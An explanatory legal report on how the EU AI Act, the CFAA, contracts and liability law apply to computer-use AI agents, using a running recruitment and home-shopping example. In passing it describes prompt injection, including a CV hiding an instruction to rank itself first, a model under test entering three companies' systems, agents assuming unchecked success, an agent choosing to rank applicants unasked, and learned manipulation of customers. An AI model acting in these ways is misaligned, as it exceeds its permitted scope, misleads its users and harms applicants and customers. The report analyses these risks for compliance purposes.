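# Legal constraints on general-purpose AI agents that operate software for their users

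## What these agents do and which rules reach them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal and carries out a series of actions towards it with limited human supervision. Some agents work only through connections that programmers have prepared for them, such as a link to a company's order database. Others operate ordinary software much as a person does, through the screen, mouse, keyboard or browser, which vendors call computer use. These agents can log in to an account, fill in a form, move files or buy a train ticket. Because so much office and household work passes through such software, one agent can serve a very wide range of purposes, and several firms can build quite different products on the same underlying model.

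No single law governs these agents. The most comprehensive statute is the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which bans some uses of AI and sets conditions on others. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that the Act covers firms that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those firms are based, as well as systems whose output people use in the EU. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against unauthorised access to computers, can apply when an agent enters a website against the site owner's wishes. Contracts and ordinary liability law apply in both the EU and the United States.

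### The computer-use loop

Suppose someone asks an agent to order printer paper. The developer documentation in Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, which covers the company's Claude models, sets out what happens next:

1. The developer's program sends the request to the model, together with a list of the actions the model may choose from. Anthropic's current list has 17, among them taking a screenshot, clicking, scrolling, typing and zooming in on part of the screen.
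2. The model sends back an instruction in a fixed format, for example a left click at a point 512 pixels across and 742 pixels down.
3. The program performs that click on the computer and captures the result, usually as a new screenshot.
4. The program returns the result to the model, which chooses the next action. The cycle repeats until the model answers in plain text instead of with an action, or until it reaches a limit that the developer has set.

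Google describes the same continuous loop for its own models, and so does OpenAI.

The model produces instructions, and a separate program carries them out or refuses them. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, "Your application owns the session, permissions, and cleanup." One of OpenAI's sample programs accepts only screenshots and a left click on one particular control, and it checks the control's position again just before clicking in case the page has moved. A developer can also write a program that carries out whatever the model returns. The computer may belong to someone other than the developer, because OpenAI also offers a browser that it hosts, and other companies rent out browsers and desktops for agents to use.

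Human approval is hard to fit into this loop because a model can return several actions together, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. Anthropic warns that such a batch can complete a multistep action within one turn, so a developer who wants a person to confirm purchases has to place the check before each action in the batch. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write a short script to operate the interface, with individual mouse and keyboard actions as the alternative. A script can contain loops and conditions, so a person asked to approve it has to understand a small program instead of a single click.

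Vendors are fairly open about what can go wrong. Text on a web page or in an image can override the user's instructions, which is known as prompt injection. Anthropic has trained its models to resist this and runs classifiers on the screenshots, but it still advises developers to keep sensitive data and actions out of the agent's reach. Anthropic also warns in its documentation that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking, and that letting it use applications that require a login raises the risk of a bad outcome. Developers who build computer use into their products must tell end users about the relevant risks and get their consent first.

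### Model, system and agent

In everyday speech, people use "model", "system" and "agent" interchangeably, though the law either distinguishes these things or does not name them. A model is the trained component that turns input into output, such as a screenshot into an instruction to click. A system is a usable product that combines a model with other components, such as an interface, and an agent is a system that also takes actions.

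The AI Act has rules for models and systems, but none written for agents. According to the legal publisher Conventus Law, the word "agent" does not appear in the Act, and the European Commission considered adding agent concepts through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, but decided against it. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Commission's official guidance page, states that agents are "not a separate category of AI" and that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are enough to cover them. An agent will typically contain a general-purpose model, and it will usually count as a system because it has some form of interface. The Commission says "typically" because people use the word "agent" for several different kinds of thing, and it calls its thinking on the subject "only preliminary".

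Guidance of this sort does not bind a court, so the wording of the Act matters more. Article 3(1) defines an AI system, in essence, as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that infers from its input how to produce outputs which can influence physical or virtual environments. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) check an agent against each element of this definition and find that it meets them all; the phrase about influencing environments fits an agent better than it fits a chatbot that only writes text. They also think the Act omits the word "agent" deliberately, because a definition by function does not need rewriting each time the technology changes. Gardhouse and colleagues are much more critical of the Act but also accept that most agents are AI systems within its meaning.

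A single agent can therefore trigger two sets of duties. Nannini and colleagues explain that when a firm builds an agent on another company's general-purpose model, the law treats the model and the system separately. The company that supplies the model has duties for it, while duties for the system fall on the firm that built the agent and sometimes on whoever uses it. The Act calls suppliers and builders "providers" and users "deployers". A model is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and fit into many downstream products. A system built on such a model is itself a general-purpose AI system if it can serve a variety of purposes, and a desktop agent that attempts whatever task its user types is a clear example. The Commission also notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can help determine whether it carries "systemic risk", which brings heavier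 obligations for its provider.

### Why generality is hard for law

Much of the law on AI applies according to what a system is for. Nannini and colleagues illustrate this by listing common kinds of agent beside the EU rules each one triggers. An agent that answers customers' questions falls under transparency and data protection rules. An agent that screens CVs and ranks candidates is a high-risk system, which the EU AI Act permits only under detailed requirements. An agent that processes invoices is subject to data protection law, but becomes high-risk if it starts judging whether people are creditworthy. Most of these agents share the same basic design, but their legal treatment depends on the field they work in, the outside actions they take and whose rights those actions affect.

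The maker of a CV-screening tool knows all of that on the day of sale, but the maker of a general-purpose agent doesn't, because the user chooses the purpose later and can change it at any time. Gardhouse and colleagues trace the difficulty to the AI Act's assumptions that a system's boundary can be drawn when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each actor has a clear role. They think these assumptions hold tolerably well for conventional AI but become "brittle" for agents. Nannini and colleagues are more hopeful. They advise providers to start by listing all of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, and to use that list to identify the legal duties. This is sound advice for an agent with a fixed set of connections, but it is hard to see how a provider could complete the list for an agent that can open any program or website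 its user can.

Some rules avoid the problem because they are triggered by an event, so nobody has to settle what the agent is for before applying them. The Act's transparency rules, for example, require providers to design systems so that people know when they are dealing with AI. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary of the Commission's guidelines on this duty, *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), an agent capable of interacting with people has to disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider cannot tell in advance whether the agent will interact with people, the provider must build and instruct it to identify itself whenever contact with a person is reasonably likely.

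Another doubt is how the Act applies to models that are still in testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports a dispute that followed several incidents in which AI models under test got into real systems. In one, a Google Gemini model accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. A Commission spokesperson said that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around events such as "placing on the market", and that experts have no clear consensus on how the regulator's powers apply before then. The gap is real but fairly narrow for this report, because a desktop agent that anybody can buy is plainly on the market, though the uncertainty about its purpose remains.

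### Five kinds of constraint

The AI Act is only part of what limits an agent. The constraints fall into five kinds, which differ in who makes them and who can rely on them.

| Constraint | Who makes it | Who can invoke it |
|---|---|---|
| Outright bans | The EU legislature, in Article 5 of the AI Act | Public authorities, on their own initiative or after a complaint |
| Conditional rules, such as those on high-risk systems, transparency and personal data | Mainly legislatures | Public authorities; under data protection law, also the people whose data it is |
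| Vendor contracts | The firm that supplies the model or the agent | That firm, against its own customer |
| Website owners' rights | Legislatures and courts, together with the site's own terms | The site owner; prosecutors where the access is a crime |
| Liability for harm | Legislatures and courts | The person who suffered the harm |

These constraints apply together. A use that the AI Act allows may still breach the vendor's contract, and a vendor's permission does not give anyone the right to enter a third party's website. The last column also matters in practice, because a regulator does not enforce a vendor's terms and a vendor may overlook a breach that does it no harm, but an injured person can sue without waiting for either of them. The second row alone covers many laws. Nannini and colleagues consider the AI Act alongside eight other EU instruments, including the General Data Protection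 Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, several of which can apply to one agent at once.

### The AI Act's timetable

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules start to apply in stages. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, changed several dates when it took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* reflects those changes.

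| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy duties and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of the bans, the model duties, the transparency rules and the literacy duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
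| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products that Annex I covers |

The first bans had been law for eighteen months before enforcement began. Providers whose systems were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to make AI-generated content detectable by machine. For agents, according to Mishcon de Reya, this duty covers content that people can perceive but not the agent's intermediate steps.

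The high-risk rules include a transitional exemption. Under the amended Article 111, in the official text on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, the rules cover a high-risk system already on the market before they start to apply only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Vendors revise agents often, so the exemption may not protect any one product for long, though that depends on how much change regulators and courts treat as significant.

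### The running example

Firm M develops a general-purpose AI model and supplies it through an API, a connection over which other companies' programs send requests and receive answers. Firm I, an unrelated company, sells a desktop agent built on Firm M's model. Firm I wrote the program that captures the screen, sends the image to the model and carries out the clicks and keystrokes that come back. It sells the agent as an all-purpose assistant to businesses and private customers in the EU and the United States.

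Employer D buys the agent and gives it to its recruiters. They tell it to open applications in D's recruitment software, compare each CV with the job description and rank the candidates. User U uses the same agent on a home computer to shop online. It logs in to shops with U's accounts, compares prices, fills the basket and pays. Both uses run on the same model and program, and neither M nor I knows in advance what D's recruiters or U will ask for.

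## Working out who is provider and who is deployer

The AI Act assigns most duties by role, so anyone assessing an agent has to work out the roles first. A company's role depends on the particular model or system. Firm I is the provider of its desktop agent, but if its accounts department uses another company's chatbot, Firm I is a deployer of that chatbot.

*Article 3*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. A person or body can also become the provider of a system by "putting it into service", which means supplying it to a deployer for first use or starting to use it oneself. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal,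 non-professional activity.

In most cases four steps are enough to assign the roles:

1. Separate the models from the systems. The running example has one of each, Firm M's model and Firm I's desktop agent.
2. For each of them, find out who developed or commissioned it and under whose name it first reached the EU market. Firm M is therefore the provider of the model, and Firm I the provider of the agent. If Firm M also sold a desktop agent of its own, it would be the provider of both its model and that agent.
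3. Find out who uses the system under their own authority, and for what. Employer D is a deployer. Its recruiters are not, because they use the agent on D's authority.
4. Check whether anyone further down the chain has rebranded, altered or repurposed the system in a way that makes them its provider.

Resellers have smaller roles. If Firm I were an American company, a Dutch business that first brought the agent into the EU under Firm I's name would be its importer, and a shop that then supplied it to customers would be a distributor.

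Outsourcing can make the provider hard to identify. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that the Act's phrase about having a system developed does not specify how much control a firm needs over outsourced work. If Employer D wrote a detailed specification, paid a contractor to build a recruiting agent and ran it under D's own name, D would very probably be the provider, even though it wrote no code. If D only chose the colours for a contractor's standard product, the contractor would more likely be the provider.

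### Private users

User U, who shops with the agent at home, is not a deployer, so the Act's duties on deployers do not bind U. This exclusion depends on whether the activity is professional. If U starts using the agent to buy stock for a small online shop, U is a deployer for those purchases. *Recital 13* repeats the exclusion without explaining where professional activity begins, so it is somewhat unclear whether someone who uses the agent to let out a spare room is a deployer.

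The exclusion does not relieve Firm I of its duties as provider. The Act covers supply "in the course of a commercial activity", and selling to households is a commercial activity for Firm I even though buying is not one for U. But a home agent has no deployer, so any safeguard that a business user would have had to supply must come from the product itself or from other law.

The new ban on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent is an example of this effect. Under the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the prohibition on using such a system applies only where "the deployer" uses it for that purpose. Read literally, this excludes a private person using the system at home. The recitals add that the same conduct may break other laws, including criminal law. U also remains bound by contracts and by the rules on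 liability for harm.

### When a buyer becomes a provider

*Article 25*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, lists three events that make a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party the provider of a high-risk system. The new provider takes on all of a provider's duties, which are much heavier than a deployer's. They include a conformity assessment, which means showing that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data and human oversight.

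Article 25 starts to apply with the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 for recruitment. Employer D cannot acquire these duties before then, and the transitional exemption may protect a system that D sets up earlier. D would still be wise to settle the question now, because if it is a provider, it may have to do a good deal of testing and paperwork.

Rebranding is the simplest of the three events. A company that puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market becomes that system's provider, although the parties may agree by contract to divide the obligations differently. This rule would apply if D bought a finished CV-screening product and put its own logo on it. It would not apply if D put its logo on Firm I's all-purpose agent, unless that agent were already high-risk.

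Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system also becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. Under Article 3, a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department later uses it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that judges candidates from video recordings. CERRE thinks these changes probably count as substantial unless the vendor had allowed for them.

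Smaller changes are much harder to classify. The same retailer might use the system for every vacancy, retrain it on the past year's applications, or adjust the scoring weights through the vendor's settings page. The vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one. CERRE leaves all four cases open because the answer depends on what the vendor covered in its original assessment. Customers have room to adjust the system if the vendor assessed it for all kinds of job and a range of weights, but they carry more of the risk if the assessment was narrow. CERRE also draws a rule of thumb from EU guidance on product law, under which a change is substantial if it requires new safeguards because the product has become more dangerous, has become dangerous in a new way, or no longer fits the risks that its maker first assessed.

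For a general-purpose agent, the most important event is a change of purpose. A third party becomes the provider if it modifies the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk, even if the code stays the same. The wording is slightly odd, because Article 3 defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, marketing and technical documents, and an employer cannot change Firm I's documents. The sensible reading is that whoever gives the system a new high-risk purpose replaces the original provider. It does not matter that D sells nothing, because putting a system into service for one's own use is enough.

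### Employer D and its job applicants

At one extreme, D's recruiters might ask the agent to correct the spelling and wording of CVs before a manager reads them. The agent is not judging anybody, so D remains a deployer. At the other extreme, a company in one of CERRE's examples licenses a general-purpose system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool takes a job description and a batch of CVs, sends them to the model with a prepared prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. CERRE concludes that this company is the provider of a high-risk system. Several ordinary office tasks fall between these extremes.

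| What D has the agent do | D's likely role | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy the wording of CVs | Deployer | The agent does not evaluate candidates |
| Summarise CVs for recruiters who rank by hand | Unclear, probably deployer | The summary prepares a decision that people make |
| Compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees | Unclear | The comparison may largely settle the ranking |
| Score and rank every applicant with a saved set of instructions | Provider of a high-risk system | D has given the agent a recruitment purpose |
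| Clear a backlog of applications, which the agent decides to do by ranking them | Unsettled | Nobody chose the high-risk purpose |

CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers of high-risk systems, even though vendors design general-purpose systems for many uses. The concern has merit, since a firm with ten employees should hardly need a conformity assessment just because someone asked for a summary. The view also suits software companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among those that supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, though CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for its contents. Still, a summary can determine who gets an interview if the recruiter reads nothing else. How far the agent's output determines the ranking therefore seems a better test than what D calls the task.

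In the running example, D's recruiters type their request into Firm I's agent, which does the same job as a purpose-built tool and affects applicants in the same way. If D saves the instruction, shares it among its recruiters and relies on the results, it has given the agent a settled purpose and has probably become a provider. If one recruiter tries the request once, it is harder to say that the system's purpose has been modified. In June 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models and some AI systems, was still preparing guidelines on these questions.

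The case in the last row of the table arises only with agents. Suppose D tells the agent to "deal with the applications by Friday", and the agent scores the candidates because that looks like the quickest way to finish. CERRE considers the rule on change of purpose poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's behaviour. D could avoid the problem by telling the agent not to evaluate candidates, or by keeping it out of the recruitment software.

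Firm I's documents also affect D's role, because the rule on change of purpose covers only systems that were not already high-risk. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses consistently across its materials. If Firm I does not exclude recruitment, it may already be the provider of a high-risk system, with D as its deployer. If Firm I consistently excludes recruitment and D uses the system to rank applicants anyway, D is likely to become the provider.

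### What the first provider must hand over

Once D becomes the provider, Firm I is no longer the provider "of that specific AI system", which here means the agent as D has set it up. It remains the provider of the agent that it sells to everyone else. Article 25(2) also requires Firm I to cooperate closely with D and to give it the information, technical access and other help that D needs to comply. Since the July 2026 amendment, the help has expressly included, where relevant:

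- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance with a provider's duties;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

For a desktop agent, the known failure modes might include assuming that a click worked without checking. They should also include prompt injection, since an applicant could hide an instruction in a CV to rank it first. Test access could mean a separate copy of the agent, on which D runs several hundred old applications before using the agent for a live vacancy.

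Firm I owes none of this help if it has "clearly specified" that its agent is not to be changed into a high-risk system. Most vendors will presumably want to say so, because adding a sentence to the terms of service takes less work than preparing documents and test access for customers they have never met. Gardhouse and colleagues note that some software providers in the United States have shifted risk management onto their users, and that this can work badly when the users have little practical control. The exemption could have the same result here. D would have all the duties of a provider but no right under Article 25(2) to the information that would help it comply.

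It is uncertain how clear the exclusion has to be. Under the draft classification guidelines, a disclaimer would not keep a system out of the high-risk category if the provider's other materials indicated that the excluded uses were feasible and foreseeable. Those guidelines address a different question, but a disclaimer too weak for that purpose probably would not release Firm I from helping D either. Firm I would therefore be unwise to rely on a clause forbidding recruitment if its advertising showed the agent sorting CVs.

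The exemption also has a drafting problem. Its opening words disapply all of paragraph 2, including the sentence that ends Firm I's role as provider. Read literally, they could leave a vendor that forbids high-risk use as a provider of the high-risk system it tried to prevent. This is probably unintended, because the rest of the exemption mentions only the duties to cooperate and to hand over documentation.

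Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully. *Recital 88*, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives model training, testing and integration into software as examples of what such suppliers contribute. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties in AI Act changes* (Luca Bertuzzi, March 2026) reported that European Parliament negotiators wanted to extend the duty to cooperate to providers of general-purpose models. The adopted paragraph expressly includes AI models. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models.

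The exemption for a vendor that has ruled out high-risk use appears only in Article 25(2). D could therefore argue that Firm I supplies an AI system for D's high-risk system and must still make a written agreement under Article 25(4). The argument is plausible on the wording alone, but it would largely defeat the exemption, so a court might well reject it. *Recital 85* (2024), which DATUREX reproduces, doesn't settle the matter. Under it, providers of general-purpose systems should cooperate closely with providers of high-risk ones "unless provided otherwise under this Regulation".

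D also has a practical difficulty because it has never dealt with Firm M, whose model it reaches only through Firm I's product. Article 25(4) does not explain what D should do if Firm M declines to negotiate. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for contracts with suppliers, which would save small firms some legal work but would not increase their bargaining power.

### What stays with the model provider

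Firm M keeps its duties for the model whatever Firm I and Employer D do with the agent. Article 53 of the Act requires Firm M to maintain technical documentation and to give integrators enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations. This requirement is Firm I's main legal means of getting information about a model it did not build and cannot inspect.

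Further duties apply if the model carries systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models. According to Nannini and colleagues, a model usually falls into this category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, or individual arithmetic steps. The European Commission can also designate a model, and the model's autonomy or use of tools can be the deciding factor. A model that is good at operating computers is therefore a stronger candidate for designation than one that only writes text, even if both took the same amount of computation to train.

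The provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to do this, which Gardhouse and colleagues describe. The provider looks for risks that arise from its own model's capabilities, and must always examine four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It then tests the model, estimates the possible harm and decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must restrict or withhold the model until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment.

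The tests must show what the model can do in practice, including as part of a larger system with tools. For Firm M, this means giving the model a screen, a mouse and a browser, setting it a goal, and watching it take a long series of actions. Single questions would reveal little about how it behaves as an agent. But Firm M will normally use its own test program, and Firm I's program may give the model different permissions or ask for human approval at different points.

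The Code also covers responsibility within the model provider. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the provider must assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The provider must describe how it assigns them in its safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages systemic risk, and give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power.

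The Code is voluntary. According to the recitals to the European Union's amending regulation, codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", which is a legal assumption that the provider has met the corresponding duties. Gardhouse and colleagues, by contrast, write that following the Code does bring this presumption. Firm M may rely on an approved code to show how it complies, but this does not guarantee that the AI Office will agree.

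### Changing the model itself

Firm I might want to train the model further, for example on recordings of people using office software. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act itself does not settle who is responsible for a general-purpose model after someone else modifies it. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

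The Commission's 2025 guidelines add a numerical indicator: whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. If Firm M trained its model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, Firm I would have to use more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations on its changes to exceed that threshold. Few integrators will come near it. Writing prompts, attaching a browser or building the program that performs the clicks uses no training computation, because these tasks change the system without changing the model.

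The threshold of a third of the original training computation keeps heavy duties away from small firms that make small adjustments, which is reasonable, but computation is a rough guide to danger. Someone could weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests with a tiny fraction of that amount. The broader test that CMS describes could in principle cover such a change. A firm that modifies a model should therefore not assume that staying below the threshold exempts it, particularly if it has removed safeguards.

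### The problem of many hands

Gardhouse and colleagues think that dividing responsibility in this way leaves agents poorly governed, a difficulty they call a "many-hands problem". Firm M knows how its model performs in tests, but it cannot foresee every program, set of tools and workplace in which the model will run. Firm I and Employer D know more about those surroundings, but they generally have less expertise and depend on what Firm M tells them. An agent's risks come from the model and its surroundings together, so no single firm sees or answers for all of them. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) supports part of this argument. It describes agentic AI as a poor fit for both the high-risk and general-purpose model categories, with much of the risk depending on deployment choices.

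A hospital example in CERRE's 2026 paper shows how this can happen even when every firm follows the rules. One system estimates each patient's surgical risk. Another vendor's system uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms after the operation. The first vendor releases a planned update that makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The update is probably not a substantial modification, but the alarms may now work less well because their vendor tuned them to the old estimates. An office agent that passes its results to other software could cause a similar problem.

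Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the amended Article 25(2) is a partial answer. It helps most if D has become the provider and Firm I has not ruled out high-risk use, because D can then demand documents, information about known failure modes and a chance to test the agent. But much of what Firm I knows about the model comes from Firm M. If Firm I has ruled out high-risk use, D has only its uncertain claim to a written agreement. If D uses the agent only to tidy CVs, neither paragraph helps, because there is no high-risk system. Many ordinary business users will be in this position, although their agents may still send a confidential file to the wrong person.

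The duties in Article 25 also cover information passing in only one direction, from the earlier firm to the later one. They do not require D to tell Firm I or Firm M how the agent behaves in its recruitment office. The Code of Practice partly makes up for this by requiring providers of models with systemic risk to monitor them after release and to collect user feedback and incident reports. But this requirement applies only to those models, and a customer may not notice that a strange ranking was an incident.

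The argument that no one sees both the model and its use is less convincing for an agent that works through an API. Firm I's program sends Firm M's model a screenshot at almost every step, along with the user's request. Firm M therefore receives a detailed record of what D's recruiters are doing, and it could run automatic checks on it. Confidentiality terms, data protection law and the number of screenshots limit what Firm M can do with the record, and it will not learn whom D eventually hired. But these are mostly limits on how Firm M can use information it already has. If Firm I ran the model on its own computers instead, Firm M would receive none of this information.

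The problem is much harder for the outside tools that an agent uses. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the firms behind these tools are often neither model providers nor system providers, so the Act relies mainly on contracts to involve them. Contracts can work for a company that knowingly supplies a tool for a high-risk system. But a computer-use agent can also open a public website to check an applicant's previous employer, and the site's owner has supplied nothing to D, Firm I or Firm M and may not know that the agent visited. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest pooling the information that firms already report under the Act in the AI Office or another central body. This would help regulators connect the known participants' reports, but it would not cover the website's owner, who has no report to make.

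## Checking a use against the EU's list of banned practices

Once the roles are clear, the next step is to check the use against the list of bans in Article 5 of the AI Act. It makes sense to do this early, because a firm cannot make a banned use lawful by documenting it well or putting a person in charge of it.

The main guide to the list is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The Commission splits each ban into conditions, and a use is banned only if it meets all of them. It also gives dozens of examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what Article 5 means. The Commission thinks authorities should read the bans narrowly, partly because breaking them carries the Act's highest fines. In early 2026, a year after the first bans took effect, the Future of Privacy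 Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* noted that no authority had announced any enforcement of them.

The table covers the eight original bans. The last column shows how each ban treats "putting into service", one of the acts that Article 5 regulates.

| Ban | What an agent operating software would have to do | Putting into service |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Harmful manipulation | Use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, such as a false deadline in a chat window, that lead people into a decision likely to cause significant harm | Covered |
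| (b) Exploitation of vulnerable people | Take advantage of someone's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour, with significant harm likely | Covered |
| (c) Social scoring | Score people on their behaviour or characteristics over time, so that they suffer in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did | Covered |
| (d) Crime prediction | Estimate the risk that a person will commit a crime from a profile or personality traits alone | Only "for this specific purpose" |
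| (e) Face scraping | Save faces indiscriminately from websites or CCTV into a database usable for facial recognition | Only "for this specific purpose" |
| (f) Emotion inference | Judge from faces, voices or typing how workers, job applicants or students feel, without a medical or safety reason | Only "for this specific purpose" |
| (g) Biometric categorisation | Sort individuals by bodily data to infer race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Only "for this specific purpose" |
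| (h) Live biometric identification | Identify people from live cameras in public places for law enforcement, outside three narrow exceptions | Not covered; the ban is on use alone |

Three of these bans will rarely affect an office or home agent. The ban on live identification concerns the police and those who act for them. The crime-prediction ban applies to private firms mainly when they perform a law enforcement task or have a legal duty to assess the risk of crime, as banks do for money laundering. It does not cover a shop that checks its customers for fraud to protect its own money. The ban on biometric categorisation requires data about the body, and the Commission does not count clothing, accessories or social media activity as such data. An agent that guessed an applicant's religion from a headscarf would therefore not break this ban, although an employer who acted on the guess would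 very probably break discrimination law.

### Placing on the market, putting into service and use

Seven of the eight bans cover three separate acts: placing a system on the market, putting it into service, and using it. Placing on the market is the first supply of a system in the EU in the course of business, including through an API or a cloud service. Putting into service is the first supply to a deployer, or a firm's own first use, for the system's intended purpose. The Act does not define use, but the Commission reads it broadly to include use at any point in a system's life, and even misuse that nobody could have foreseen.

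Firm I places its desktop agent on the market when it first offers the agent in the EU. Employer D uses the agent whenever D's recruiters give it a task. D cannot rely on Firm I's terms of service as a defence, because the Commission holds deployers to the bans even if the vendor's contract excludes the use.

The Commission puts two limits on the exclusion for private users such as User U. It treats any activity that regularly earns a person money as professional, so someone who regularly lets out a spare room with the agent's help would be a deployer. It also does not treat a crime as a purely personal activity, even if the criminal gains nothing. If U used the agent to defraud an elderly neighbour, U could not rely on the exclusion.

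Points (d) to (g) ban putting a system into service only "for this specific purpose", a limit that protects firms selling general-purpose tools. Suppose Firm I sets up its agent at Employer D as a general office assistant. A model that can read screenshots may also be able to describe a person's mood from their face in a video call. Under the limit, Firm I puts an emotion-reading system into service only if it supplies the agent for reading emotions. Otherwise, it might be doing so in a workplace every time it signed up a business customer. D does not get this protection, because the ban on use has no similar limit.

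Points (a) to (c) do not contain these words, so a firm cannot answer a charge of manipulation simply by showing that it sold the agent for another purpose.

Read literally, the words limit only putting into service, so the first sale of an agent might break a ban that its later installation would not. For face scraping, the Commission avoids this result by applying the same limit to placing on the market. For emotions, however, the Commission suggests in a footnote to its guidelines that capability alone may be enough when a firm places a system on the market. The narrower reading of the ban seems better, since the other could cover almost any model that handles images or sound. Firm I may still have to guard against foreseeable misuse.

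### The elements of manipulation and exploitation

Under point (a), an authority has to establish a technique, a distortion of behaviour and significant harm, with a plausible causal link between them.

The technique can be subliminal, manipulative or deceptive. Subliminal techniques work below conscious awareness, for example by showing images too briefly for people to notice. Manipulative techniques aim to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, often by exploiting a bias or a mood. A technique can count as manipulative even if the person notices it. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

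The Act refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, but the Commission does not require that any human intended the manipulation. An AI system can learn such techniques from its training data, or from training that rewards it for answers people approve of. An agent told only to raise sales could therefore fall under the ban even if nobody meant it to manipulate customers. This is a broad reading of "purposefully", and a court that followed the Commission's own advice to interpret the bans narrowly might reject it. The Commission excludes incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions. It also generally excludes ordinary factual errors by a generative model if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive fields such as health.

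The technique must then have the "objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have. Either is enough. A shop that designs its agent to confuse customers has the objective, and the effect is present if the agent's messages confuse customers without anyone at the shop intending it.

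Following consumer law, the Commission accepts an effect that is likely but has not yet happened. The Act's wording is less clear, because it also describes the technique as "causing them to take a decision". The usual test is the effect on the average member of the affected group. If the agent tailors its messages to each person, an authority may instead look at how they affected a particular individual.

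Significant harm is required in every case, even when someone meant to manipulate. The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and it must have happened or be reasonably likely. The Commission sets no minimum sum of money. It considers how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. Bruises and temporary discomfort are not normally significant, but small harms can be significant when combined.

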